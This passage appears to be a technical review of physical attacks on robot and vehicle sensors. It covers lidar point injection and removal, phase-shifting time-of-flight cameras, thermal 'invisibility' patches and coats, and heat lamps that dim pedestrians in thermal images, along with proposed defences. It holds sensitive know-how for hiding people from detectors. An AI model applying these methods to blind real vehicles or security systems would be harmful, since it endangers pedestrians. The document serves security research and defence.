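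They say the method extends to other systems with structured-light cameras, but they did not test it on a robot. The weakness does carry over, because a camera that projects a fixed pattern cannot distinguish a copy from the original. The set-up is much harder to transfer. The photograph stood half a metre from the camera, and the success rate fell to about 30% once the attacker's projector was more than 6 centimetres to the side. On a moving robot, the attacker's projector would practically have to move with it, and someone would have to cover the robot's own projector. A fixed camera above a sorting table is a more plausible target than a camera on a delivery robot.

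Many robots instead carry stereo cameras with a projector. These should resist an attack that projects false dots, because they compare two live images rather than one image with a stored pattern. Dots that an attacker projects onto a flat board appear in both images at the board's true disparity, wherever on the board they land. A repeating pattern of light might still cause false matches, as a printed one does.

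As a defence, Wu and colleagues suggest randomly changing the dot pattern, so that an attacker would have to record the current pattern and reshape it before the next change. Software could also check how much of the image contains depth data, since a small projector covers only part of the view. They tested neither idea.

### Time-of-flight cameras and the arithmetic of added light

An indirect time-of-flight camera calculates distance from the lag of its own oscillating light. Light takes 2d/c seconds to reach a surface at distance d and return, where c is the speed of light. If the oscillation repeats f times a second, it advances in that time by a phase φ of 2πf × 2d/c radians, so

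d = cφ/(4πf)

The readings repeat once φ reaches 2π, so the longest unambiguous distance is

d_max = c/(2f)

A time-of-flight camera that modulates its light at 20 megahertz can measure distance unambiguously only up to 7.5 metres. A wall at 9 metres delays the light by one full cycle and a further 72°, but the camera can measure only the 72°, so it reports 1.5 metres.

An attacker could produce a different error by adding light that shifts the phase. This example is derived from the formula, not from a measured attack. Each oscillation that reaches a pixel can be treated as an arrow whose length is its strength and whose angle is its phase, and the pixel measures the sum of the arrows. Suppose a surface returns light at 90°, which at 20 megahertz means a distance of about 1.9 metres, and an attacker adds equally strong light at 0°, in step with the camera's emission. The sum lies at 45°,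 so the camera reports about 0.9 metres, half the true distance. If the added light is only a quarter as strong, the sum lies at 76° and the camera reports about 1.6 metres. Dark or distant surfaces return little light, so their readings would be easier to shift.

An attacker cannot shift the measured phase with a steady lamp, because the camera subtracts samples taken half a cycle apart, which cancels constant light. As Jungerman and colleagues note, strong background light instead weakens the contrast of the oscillation, and a saturated pixel clips the measurement. To produce one stable false distance, the attacker's light has to oscillate at the camera's frequency and stay in step with it. At 20 megahertz, a frequency error of one part in a million is 20 hertz, so the added light would drift through a full cycle relative to the camera 20 times a second, and the distance reading would wander.

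Cameras that combine several frequencies would be harder to mislead in this way. At 40 megahertz, light from the same surface returns with a phase of 180°, opposite the attacker's signal at 0°. The two oscillations cancel, so the pixel would receive plenty of light but no measurable oscillation. A camera could treat that combination as a warning, although ordinary reflections can produce something similar.

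These reflections are a well-known source of error called multipath interference. In a corner, some of the light bounces off both walls before it returns, and the camera combines it with the light that returns directly. In *Multipath Interference Suppression in Indirect Time-of-Flight Imaging via a Novel Compressed Sensing*, Du, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded a corner that appeared to bulge where the walls met, and a wall behind glass whose measured depth fluctuated widely. This confirms that added light distorts the reading in a real camera, even without an attacker. Their method takes measurements at many phase shifts and works out which combination of distances would explain them, and it restored the corner's sharp edge. However, it identifies the main return partly by its strength, so a strong artificial return might well displace the real one, which they did not test.

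Searches of the research literature and the web found no published attack on a time-of-flight camera aboard a robot. The survey of robotic vehicles by Xu and colleagues does not cover these cameras either, so the lack of published attacks may be due more to few attempts than to any strength in the cameras' design.

The nearest published attack targets systems that try to detect fake photographs made by photographing a screen. These systems estimate depth from the colour image and compare it with a time-of-flight measurement, in which the screen is flat. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara put a hot mirror, a sheet of glass that transmits visible light but reflects infrared, in front of the two sensors. The colour camera recorded a person on a monitor through the glass, while the depth sensor measured a cardboard figure off to the side. The estimated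 and measured depths agreed well enough that the detector Scoop raised no alarm in any of 318 video frames.

The depth sensor in this attack received its own light back from a real object, so a secret pattern or pulse would not have prevented it. The mirror must be in front of both sensors, which makes the attack awkward against a moving robot. Ishizue and colleagues propose capturing colour and depth in the same part of the spectrum with a single sensor, so that no mirror can separate them.

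### False points in a lidar scan

A pulsed lidar measures one delay at a time, so a false pulse can replace a measurement instead of shifting it slightly. The lidar fires in a known direction and waits for an echo. If another pulse arrives during that wait, the lidar may record it as a point in that direction, at a distance determined only by the pulse's arrival time.

An attacker who records the lidar's pulse and sends it back can only create false points farther away than the attacker's device, because the pulse has already travelled that far. But older spinning lidars fire at fixed intervals, so an attacker who has learned the timing can send a false pulse that arrives before a returned one could, making the false point appear closer than the device.

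*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes placing false points on all 16 scan lines of a Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning lidar common in research, across 8° of its horizontal view. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that an attacker could reliably place at most 200 points. A nearby car normally returns far more, but a distant or half-hidden car also returns only a few. Detectors learn to accept such sparse clusters, and the study's attack exploited this by placing a false cluster close to the vehicle. In a simulator, such false obstacles had serious safety consequences, and an attacker could also use them to hold a vehicle at a traffic light.

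False points can also mislead a robot about its own position. A robot with a lidar often finds its position by aligning each new scan with earlier scans or a map, and false points can shift this alignment. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a lidar-equipped robot during a long journey. It uses a score that measures how easily false points can disrupt the alignment.

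Places with many distinctive walls and corners resisted such attacks better, because the real points outweighed the false ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, raised the attack's success rate in cities and buildings by making the false points change over time to suit the alignment software. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of movement with one from the robot's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and receive no light. They report that it detects the attacks accurately and reduces the resulting drift. Inertial estimates also accumulate errors, so this defence should catch a sudden false movement more easily than a very slow one.

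### Making real points disappear

Besides adding points to make a car stop unnecessarily, an attacker can remove points to hide a pedestrian. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) shows how to remove points using two ordinary features of lidar systems.

A single lidar pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a window and the wall behind it. By default, most of the spinning lidars that Cao and colleagues examined keep only the strongest echo. The sensor and the driving software also discard points very close to the lidar, because these usually come from rain or the vehicle's own roof. The VLP-16 lidar discards points closer than 40 centimetres, and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, sets the limit for that sensor at 90 centimetres.

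The attack sends a strong false echo that appears to come from very near the lidar, where a filter discards all echoes. The lidar keeps the false echo instead of the weaker one from a pedestrian, and the filter then deletes it, so neither echo remains. In a test with a traffic cone, the attack still removed the cone when the lidar was set to keep two echoes.

The false points in a removal attack don't have to form a convincing object, so they are easier to place than those in an injection attack. With improved equipment, Cao and colleagues reliably removed every point across 45° of the view indoors, about 3,600 points. Outdoors, the attack worked from up to 10 metres away. It removed fewer points at greater distances, and fewer in daylight than at night.

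Hiding one person takes a gap much narrower than 45°. The removal was simulated on 200 obstacles from the KITTI recordings, at distances between 6 and 28 metres. The tests used the detectors of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and a research detector called PointPillars. Depending on the detector, a gap of 2° to 8° was enough to make it miss the average pedestrian, and a gap of 6° to 23° the average vehicle. Two of the three detectors failed before all the points were gone. Models that combine the lidar with a camera also missed many of the obstacles.

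In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo approached a pedestrian or a stationary car at up to 32 kilometres per hour. Even a 5° gap caused collisions, although it hid the obstacle for only part of the journey. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 32 kilometres per hour and 6 metres per second squared, that is about 6.6 metres, so the car cannot stop in time if the obstacle reappears closer than that. The simulation assumed that every point in the gap vanished, which is the best case for the attacker.

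Cao and colleagues drove a car towards a traffic cone from 5 metres away at about 5 kilometres per hour, while a camera-guided device at the roadside aimed the laser. They report a success rate of 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points and 83.6% for removing all of them. The failures came mainly from imprecise aim. The test shows that the attack can follow a moving target, but the low speed and short distance make it weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

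Defences against false objects did not help against removal attacks. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* had introduced one such defence, CARLO, which rejects a detected vehicle if the points around it are inconsistent with a solid object. CARLO has nothing to examine when an object is removed completely, and it made partial removal easier. The average gap needed to hide a pedestrian shrank from 3.3° to 2.7° because CARLO classified the few remaining points as an attack and deleted them too.

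Cao and colleagues tested two detectors of their own on simulated and real recordings of the removal attack. One looks for suspicious shadows in the scan, the areas behind objects that the laser does not reach. It caught 91.2% of attacks and correctly passed 82.5% of clean samples. The other uses the horizontal angles of the points. It caught all the attacks and passed 99.98% of clean samples. If each sample is one scan and the lidar makes ten scans a second, the shadow method would raise a false alarm almost twice a second, and the angle method about once every eight minutes. An alarm from either detector can be used to slow the car, but neither method can restore the missing pedestrian to the scan.

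### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

The removal attack depends on knowing when the lidar will fire. Newer lidars randomise this timing, which defeats attacks that have to synchronise with it. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) describes how attackers got around this by giving up precision. A high-frequency attack floods the receiver with strong pulses, so that some arrive almost every time the lidar waits for an echo, regardless of when it fires.

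Jamming a lidar sensor replaces the real points with scattered false ones. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the result is close to random noise, and software that receives only the finished points cannot separate real points from false ones or recover the scene. The paper proposes using the full waveform instead, because it may still contain the real echo. The waveform is the record of all the light that arrives after each pulse, before the sensor selects an echo.

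Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers introduced to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. Sato and colleagues list models from Livox and Hesai that have it. The details are not public, but researchers believe that the lidar sends two pulses in quick succession, at a varying interval, and accepts only echoes that arrive as a pair with the same interval. It would therefore reject a single false pulse. The original high-frequency attack had very limited success against such lidars.

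An attacker who fires many pulses can still fool a lidar that checks the interval between pulses, because some pairs will have the right interval by chance. Firing faster produces more of these matches, but it also makes the laser overheat and lose power. The adaptive attack by Sato and colleagues avoids this by estimating roughly when the lidar scans the area to be hidden and firing only then, so the laser can cool in between. This allowed the same laser to fire at more than 25 times the original pulse frequency. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high.

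Sato and colleagues also tested the attacks at higher speeds. They targeted a car driving at 60 kilometres per hour from as far as 110 metres away, whereas earlier tests had reached 5 kilometres per hour at most. The road was straight and flat, and they knew the height of the lidar in advance. An ordinary camera could find the lidar only from within about 5 metres, but an infrared camera could detect the lidar's own light from more than 100 metres away.

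The original high-frequency attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance at that speed. The adaptive attack against fingerprinting succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away. A car that detects the obstacle again at that distance can still stop if it reacts promptly, so fingerprinting may offer some protection in traffic even though the attack defeats it. In a separate test, a car controlled by Autoware failed to detect an object the size of a sports utility vehicle, and the removal attack led to a hard crash into a mock parked car.

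A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but each extra pulse adds laser power, and lidars must stay within eye-safety limits. Dividing the same power among more pulses would shorten the lidar's range.

### A lidar chip that also checks brightness

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, strengthen the fingerprint without adding pulses. Their lidar chip is designed to vary both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their brightness at random for each measurement. The receiver should accept a pair only if

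|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and brightness ratio that the lidar sent, Δt′ and r′ are those it received, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken an echo, but they weaken both pulses of a pair equally, so the ratio survives the journey. An attacker who matches the interval by accident is unlikely to match the ratio as well.

Measuring brightness normally requires a fast converter that runs constantly and uses a lot of power. The new chip switches its converter on only around the peak of a pulse, which cuts the converter's power by 99%. The receiving circuit uses 3.1 milliwatts per channel, while the earlier designs in the paper's comparison use at least 7.2. In an indoor test without an attack, the prototype measured distances of up to 120 metres to a surface that reflects 90% of the light, and up to 50 metres to one that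 reflects 10%.

The researchers then attacked the prototype with the high-frequency method while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without the brightness check, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared, but with it 73% of the measurements were correct and the pedestrian was visible again. Unlike an alarm, the check preserves the distance measurements.

In the test, however, Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the recordings afterwards. They have not yet shown the chip sending random pairs and checking them as they arrive. They also tested only the original high-frequency attack, not the adaptive version that defeats timing fingerprints. The ratio is reliable only while the receiver is not saturated, so a strong enough flood might still make the lidar reject its own echoes, leaving holes in the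 scan instead of false distances.

Nonaka and colleagues say that stopping attackers who relay the lidar's own pulses would take additional defences. A relayed pair of pulses can keep both the interval and the brightness ratio, so it carries a valid fingerprint. The delay prevents the pair from creating a point closer than the attacker's device. But if the pair is stronger than the real echo, a lidar that keeps only the strongest return could still report empty road where a pedestrian is standing.

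## Hiding people from thermal detectors with hot and cold materials

A thermal camera emits no light, so an attacker has no pulse to copy or echo to replace. To hide a person from the camera, an attacker has to change the heat that leaves the person's clothes. Nearly all the research on this targets neural networks that detect pedestrians in thermal images. The attackers in these studies wear or carry a pattern of warm and cool areas.

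### What an attacker can change

A printed colour pattern is useless here, because ink and paper look almost alike to a thermal camera. The attacker has to change a surface's temperature or its emissivity. Each square metre of the surface radiates a power of

M = εσT⁴

where ε is the emissivity, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant.

If a jacket's surface is at 30°C and its surroundings are at 20°C, a cooling pack that brings one area down to 24°C makes that area look darker in a thermal image. A metallic film with an emissivity of 0.3 has a similar effect without cooling the jacket. Most of the radiation coming from the film is reflected from the surroundings, so it appears to be at about 23°C. Insulation also works, because it keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface.

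None of these methods allows fine detail, because heat spreads sideways. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) first let a program choose every pixel of a patch, as is usual for colour images. The patch cut the detector's average precision (AP) by 74.57% when pasted into stored thermal images. But it consisted of fine grey noise that would have been very hard to make out of warm and cool materials, so they abandoned it. In practice, an attacker can use only a few smooth regions, choosing each one's temperature, shape and position on the body.

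The studies search for a good arrangement in slightly different ways, but they all solve roughly the same problem:

minimise over θ in Ω: (1/N) Σᵢ E_t [ s( t( P(xᵢ, θ) ) ) ]

Here θ is the arrangement, xᵢ is one of N images of people, and P pastes the arrangement onto the person. The function t applies a random change, such as a new viewing angle, a different brightness or a fold in the cloth. s is the detector's confidence that it has found a person, and E_t averages over the random changes. Without that average, the search tends to find a pattern that works in one photograph but fails when the person turns. Ω is the set of arrangements that someone could make and wear. White-box attackers can solve the problem by calculation, and black-box attackers can solve it by trial and error.

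### Light bulbs on a board

Zhu and colleagues believed they were the first to carry out a physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. They found that the warm spot a small light bulb makes in a thermal image closely follows a bell-shaped curve. A board of bulbs therefore appears as a sum of such spots, and the program that designs the pattern only has to choose the bulbs' positions, which reduced the number of variables almost a thousandfold. In stored images, the bulb pattern cut the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, by 64.12%.

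In the physical test, people walked the same path three times: once with the bulb board, once with a blank board of the same size, and once with no board. The researchers recorded 20 videos, half of them indoors, at distances between 3 and 15 metres, which gave 1,853 frames for each condition. AP fell by 34.48% with the bulb board and by 14.91% with the blank board.

Any board covers part of the torso, which makes the person harder for a detector to recognise. In this test, that accounts for about 43% of the fall. Had Zhu and colleagues tested only the bulbs, they would have credited the pattern with all of it. Several later studies lack this control in their physical trials, so it is hard to know how much of their success comes from the pattern.

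### Clothing that works from all sides

The bulb board works only from the front, and anyone nearby can see it, so members of the same group turned to clothing in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022). Their pattern resembles a QR code, with each square either insulated or not. They repeated it across the cloth and, during optimisation, pasted random pieces of it, bent like cloth, onto people in stored images. Whichever part of the garment faces the camera should then have some effect.

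Five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from a fixed camera, wearing four garments in turn. The researchers collected 900 frames for each garment.

| Garment | Fall in YOLOv3's AP |
|---|---|
| Optimised pattern of insulation | 64.6% |
| Random pattern of insulation | 28.3% |
| Insulation everywhere | 22.8% |
| Ordinary clothes | 4.0% |

Full insulation blocks the most heat, but it was less effective than even a random pattern. The wearer's head and hands stay warm, and a uniformly cool body probably still has the outline of a person. The optimised pattern leaves much of the heat visible but breaks up the shape that the detector has learned to recognise.

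The detector missed the wearer in more than 80% of frames at 3 to 7 metres, but this miss rate dropped quickly at longer distances. It was lowest when the volunteers stood side-on, perhaps because less of the pattern was visible. The pattern also transferred poorly to other detectors. In stored images, it cut the AP of Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of the image to each other), by only 13.7%. A new pattern optimised on four detectors at once cut it by 24.7%.

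### Blocks, shapes and grids found by search

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *HOTCOLD Block*, used warming and cooling pastes that a person can wear out of sight, unlike insulation on the outside of a coat, which looks odd. Each paste appears in a thermal image as a plain light or dark block, so they optimised only the blocks' size, shape and position. They used particle swarm optimisation, a black-box search in which many candidate arrangements move through the space of possibilities, each drawn towards the best arrangement it has found and the best that any of them has found.

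Optimisation mattered less as the blocks grew. Attack success rate here is the share of normally detected people that the detector misses under attack. In stored images with seven blocks of the largest size, it was 89.9% for the optimised arrangement, 64.6% for random blocks and 88.4% for a second control, which Wei and colleagues call manual-random. Their physical trials used 112 images of people within 4 metres of the camera.

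*Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) quotes a physical success rate of 64.8% for that attack from the front. According to the paper, a 2023 white-box attack that uses irregular patches of insulation with optimised shapes does not work from different angles. The paper's own black-box attack puts warm and cold blocks on the front, side and back of the body. In physical trials at 3.8 to 8.6 metres, its success rate ranged from 40.8% to 100%, depending on distance and angle.

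The physical trials did not include random blocks for comparison. In stored images, random blocks of the same number and size scored 44.6%, while the optimised blocks scored 49.2%, so the search may have contributed little to the physical result.

The physical scores at 3.8 metres also look contradictory. The success rate was 100% from every angle, but the detector's AP was between 23% and 66%, when it should be zero if the detector missed everyone. This is probably because AP covers all confidence thresholds, while the success rate uses only one. The detector may still have been finding many of these people with a confidence just below that threshold, in which case a system with a lower threshold would have reported them.

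Later black-box studies used different shapes. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports average success rates in physical attacks of 61.1% for lines, 61.2% for triangles and 96.2% for ellipses. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) arranges cold patches in a grid.

### One cold pattern for everyone

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a single arrangement of cold patches that works on any person. Many black-box attacks look for a new arrangement for each image, which is no use to someone who has to put the patches on before the camera sees them. The pattern is a grid of blocks with curved edges. The search can switch each block on or off and bend its edges, within limits that keep neighbouring blocks from merging. It applies each candidate pattern to every person in the dataset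 and keeps the ones that lower the detector's average confidence most.

They describe this as the first universal physical attack on thermal pedestrian detectors and say the bulb board and the insulated clothing are specific to one person or scene. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies, which also optimised one pattern over a whole set of pedestrians. At most, the attack can be the first universal one among black-box attacks.

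"Universal" also means only that one pattern is used for all the people in a dataset. In the main digital tests, the researchers optimised a new pattern for each pairing of the nine detectors and five datasets. They counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence fell below 0.5.

| Dataset | Average success over nine detectors | Least affected detector | Most affected detector |
|---|---|---|---|
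| FLIR v1_3 | 58.8% | DETR, 20.2% | Faster R-CNN, 89.9% |
| FLIR v2 | 63.4% | Deformable DETR, 24.4% | Faster R-CNN, 94.8% |
| LLVIP | 72.1% | YOLOv3, 45.5% | Mask R-CNN, 97.2% |
| MFNet | 77.9% | DETR, 46.8% | Mask R-CNN, 95.2% |
| M3FD | 52.6% | DETR, 12.8% | Mask R-CNN, 91.7% |

The researchers separately tested whether a pattern could be reused on other datasets and detectors. A pattern optimised for YOLOv3 on the FLIR v1_3 images scored 62.4% there and between 34.3% and 77.0% on the other four datasets. On the eight other detectors, it scored from 14.3% on DETR to 63.3% on YOLOF. The detector figures probably overstate how well the pattern transfers, because they are consistent with counting only images in which it had already fooled YOLOv3. For example, 62.42% is 98 out of 157, and the 60.20% reported for Faster R-CNN is 59 out of 98.

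Much of the effect seems to come from having blocks on the body at all. When Hu and colleagues replaced the particle swarm with random search, which keeps the best of many random patterns, the attack's success rate on YOLOv3 fell only from 62.4% to 55.4%. White blocks, which represent hot patches, still had a success rate of 51.6%.

In the physical trials, people wore cold patches arranged in the optimised pattern. The attack's success rate against YOLOv3 was 100% at 4.8 to 6 metres and fell to 85.3% at 8.4 metres. The researchers report an overall rate of 92.59%, but the rates they list for the seven distances average about 95%, and they don't explain the difference.

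The physical evidence behind this figure is thin. It comes from 232 images taken with one camera and tested on one detector, and the researchers don't report the number of participants or the air temperature. If most of the images show the same one or two people, the effective sample is much smaller than 232. The researchers also report no images of the same people without patches or with randomly placed patches, so the trials can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of any cold object on the chest. They didn't physically test the patches on DETR, which resisted the attack best on three of the five datasets.

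The missing air temperature matters because the patches stay at about 24°C. On a warm evening, they are cooler than the clothes around them. On a freezing night, the outside of a thick coat may be well below 24°C, so the patches would appear as warm spots if their temperature reached the surface. At some air temperature in between, they would match the coat and disappear. In the 2023 study of infrared blocks, Hu and colleagues varied the brightness of the blocks in stored images. Dark blocks scored 73.9%, but blocks about as bright as the pedestrians scored 28.1%.

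### A more thorough physical trial

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, answer several of these questions for a different attack. They fixed pieces of insulation inside an ordinary-looking coat and chose the positions using a 3D model of a clothed person, coloured with real thermal photographs. The model let them optimise the pattern for every viewing direction at once. They attacked YOLOv9, a much newer detector than YOLOv3.

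The researchers recorded 100 videos of eight volunteers at 3, 5 and 7 metres. The optimised coats had a success rate of 80.1% indoors and 76.9% outdoors. With the same number of insulating pieces in random positions, the rates were 26.5% and 23.0%, and with ordinary clothes they were 7.1% and 8.4%. The rates for ordinary clothes are above zero because all of these figures include people the detector would have missed anyway. The gap of more than 50 points between the optimised and random coats is the best evidence in this line of work that the arrangement itself hides people.

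The rate stayed above 74% in sun, cloud and fog, and fell from 83.2% to 77.8% over five hours of wear. Crossing the arms over the chest reduced the rate from 81.1% to 60.8% because the arms covered part of the pattern. The attack weakened quickly beyond 8 metres. Above about 30°C, the insulating pieces approach body temperature and the pattern fades.

The coat worked less well on detectors that the researchers had not used to design it. In physical trials, it scored 50.1% on YOLOv8 and 18.6% on the transformer-based DINO. A second coat, optimised on three detectors together, raised these figures to 68.3% and 57.3%. In stored images, the second pattern scored 81.0% on DETR, the detector that best resisted the cold patches. Transformers may be harder to fool with patterns made for other networks, but evidently such patterns can still fool them.

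### How far the results reach

The studies cover a narrow range of situations, and the short distances are probably the most important limit. Most of the physical trials took place within 10 metres, and many of the digital ones don't extend much further. The bulb study, both block studies and the cold-patch study kept only images of people more than 120 pixels tall. The camera that recorded the main FLIR dataset has 512 rows of pixels and a vertical field of view of 37°, so its focal length is about 765 pixels. A person 1.7 metres tall is therefore 120 pixels tall in the image at a distance of about 11 metres (765 × 1.7 / 120).

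A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so it has to detect a pedestrian before it reaches the distances at which most of these attacks have been shown to work. A camera with a longer lens would show the pattern clearly from farther away, so the limit varies with the lens. Still, the results apply more directly to a security camera over a gate or a slow warehouse robot than to a car in traffic.

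The clothing trials used fixed cameras, and no trial put the camera on a moving vehicle. Nearly all the scores are for single frames. If a detector missed a person in 80% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of missing that person in ten consecutive frames would be about 11%. Real frames are not independent, because the pattern stays the same while the person walks, so the true figure could be much higher. The studies don't report how often a person stays hidden throughout an approach, and they didn't test a system that tracks people from frame to frame or decides when to brake.

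These attacks all leave the thermal camera working normally, unlike attacks that use heat lamps to disturb the camera's own processing. Most leave the wearer visible to a colour camera, although some researchers have designed clothing that works against both thermal and colour cameras.

### Defences

Because the patches cover only part of the body, a defender can try to restore the image before detection. Hu and colleagues tested inpainting, in which a program fills in the suspicious area from its surroundings. On the MFNet images, where their cold pattern had its best result against YOLOv3, inpainting reduced the attack's success rate from 86.2% to 66.1%. They suggest that the smooth blocks are harder to remove than fine noise and that the repair may also damage the parts of the body that the detector needs. Even if the program finds the right area, it has to guess the heat pattern of the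 covered part of the body, which the camera never recorded.

Zhu and colleagues used stored images to test nine defences against the 2026 coat. Three were programs designed to find and remove adversarial patches, and the best of these, DIFFender, lowered the coat's success rate by about 10 percentage points. Simple filters, such as smoothing the image or reducing the number of grey levels, lowered it by about 4 points.

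Adversarial training gave better but very uneven results:

| Attack | Defence | Success before | Success after, same pattern | Success after, attack run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared blocks | Adversarial training | 49.2% | Not reported | 14.9% |
| Universal cold pattern | Adversarial training | 86.2% | 28.2% | 36.9% |
| Universal cold pattern | Inpainting | 86.2% | 66.1% | Not tested |
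| Coat designed on a 3D model | Adversarial training | 86.4% | 75.1% | Not tested |
| Coat designed on a 3D model | DIFFender | 86.4% | 76.1% | Not tested |

The last column shows the adaptive attacks, which were tested only on adversarial training. The other defences had already failed against the old pattern, so an adaptive attack could only have made their results worse. Against adversarial training, the adaptive cold pattern recovered only part of its effect.

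The share of attacked images in the training data may explain why the coat was so much harder to defend against. Zhu and colleagues used one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share cut the detector's AP on clean images by more than 10%. For the cold pattern, Hu and colleagues mixed attacked and clean images at a ratio of 5 to 1, but they don't report how well the retrained detector finds people without patches. In the 2023 study of infrared blocks, the detector's AP on clean test images rose from 90.7% to 95.4% after retraining. That attack was much weaker to begin with, so it may have been easier to train against.

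The 2022 clothing study tested smoothing, adversarial training and combinations of the two as defences. The best defence raised the detector's AP under attack from 12.3% to 36.8%. All of these defence tests used stored images, so no one has shown a retrained detector finding a person who is actually wearing one of the patterns.

A simpler countermeasure is to lower the confidence threshold for reporting a person. Zhu and colleagues found that their 2026 coat became less effective as they lowered the threshold, though it still hid people better than a random pattern did at every threshold they tried. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms, which may be more tolerable for a security guard than in a vehicle that brakes each time.

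## Attacks on the image processing inside thermal cameras

Cold patches or an insulated coat change the heat that reaches a thermal camera from the wearer, and the camera records that change correctly. A hot object elsewhere in the scene leaves the person's heat unaltered, but it can cause the camera's own processing to make the person fade from the image or to add a person who isn't there.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues caused both failures with a $20 ceramic heat lamp made for terrariums. The lamp reached 240°C, which is too cool to glow visibly, so a passing driver would see nothing unusual. They used it to exploit weaknesses in the camera's equalization, its non-uniformity correction (also called calibration) and its lens.

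Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three cameras, the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130, which they label in their conference slides as cameras for cars, robots and drones. They ran the images through YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, three detectors they had retrained on thermal images. Every detector receives an image that is already wrong, so the attacker, unlike the designers of the worn patterns, doesn't have to search for a pattern that fools a particular detector.

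### How a hot object dims a pedestrian

Plateau equalization starts by counting how many pixels share each raw value. The camera then caps each count at a set number, called the plateau limit, and redistributes the excess.

According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a scene with many different temperatures can leave this step with nothing to do. An image of 640 by 512 pixels has 327,680 pixels. If they are spread evenly over only 50 raw values, each value has about 6,550 pixels, well above a limit of 2,500. If they are spread over 200 values, each has about 1,640, so no count reaches the limit and there is no excess to redistribute. The camera then behaves as if it used the simplest, linear method:

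I_eq = α × 255 × (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min)

Here, I is the raw value of a pixel, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the image, and α is a scaling factor that depends on the camera. The researchers found that α = 0.83 fitted the T2S best.

Suppose α is 1, the coldest pixel has a raw value of 6,800, the hottest has 7,500, and a pedestrian has 7,250. The pedestrian's brightness is 255 × 450/700, or about 164. If a hot object raises the maximum to 9,500, that brightness drops to 255 × 450/2,700, or about 43. A road surface at 7,000 would drop from 73 to 19, so the contrast between the pedestrian and the road would fall from 91 levels to 24. These values are realistic, since people in the study had raw values between 7,000 and 7,500, and an object at 80°C had a raw value of about 9,500. The lamp at full heat was much hotter than 80°C.

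The explanation based on the plateau limit is open to doubt because the textbook algorithm behaves differently. That algorithm sets each brightness from a running total of the clipped counts, so a limit that no count reaches leaves ordinary histogram equalization, which is not linear. A very low limit, by contrast, makes the mapping nearly linear. Commercial cameras may well differ from the textbook version, and the measured brightness is better evidence than the explanation.

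A lamp 3 metres from the T2S reduced the brightness of a pedestrian 5 metres away by up to 91%. At full heat, the lamp reduced it by 91% from 2 metres and by 50% from 20 metres. The effect probably weakens with distance because a small, distant lamp covers few pixels and the lens blurs it into its cooler surroundings. The pedestrian's position made no difference, as the formula predicts, so the attacker can put the lamp anywhere in the camera's view.

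To find out how often ordinary scenes meet the condition for linear behaviour, the researchers examined three collections of thermal images. These are the shares of images in which no count reached the plateau limit:

| Dataset | Limit of 2,500 | Limit of 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR (driving) | 19% | 32% |
| ASL | 35% | 56% |
| LTIR | 61% | 70% |

The limit is a number of pixels, so images from a camera with fewer pixels would meet the condition more easily, which may explain part of the difference between the datasets. The FLIR images are the most relevant of the three to cars, and about four-fifths of them do not meet the condition at a limit of 2,500 pixels.

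### What the dimming does to detectors

To measure the effect on detectors, Bhupathiraju and colleagues recorded the lamp with the Boson at various temperatures and distances, pasted it into raw images from the FLIR validation set, and applied the linear formula to the composites. Because the experiment assumes linear behaviour throughout, it shows how much that behaviour would harm detection, but not how often a camera on the road would behave that way.

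They also simulated the lamp with two other equalization methods, CLAHE and BBHE. CLAHE equalizes each region of the image separately, so a hot object mainly disturbs its own surroundings, and an attacker would have to place it near the target. BBHE splits the pixel values at their mean and equalizes the two halves separately. A hot object shifts that mean, which changes where the values are split.

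| Detector | Pedestrian AP without the lamp | Pedestrian AP, linear method, lamp at 150°C | Pedestrians missed with CLAHE | Pedestrians missed with BBHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | Below 0.1 | 69% | 72% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.30 | Below 0.1 | 66% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | Below 0.1 | 81% | 87% |

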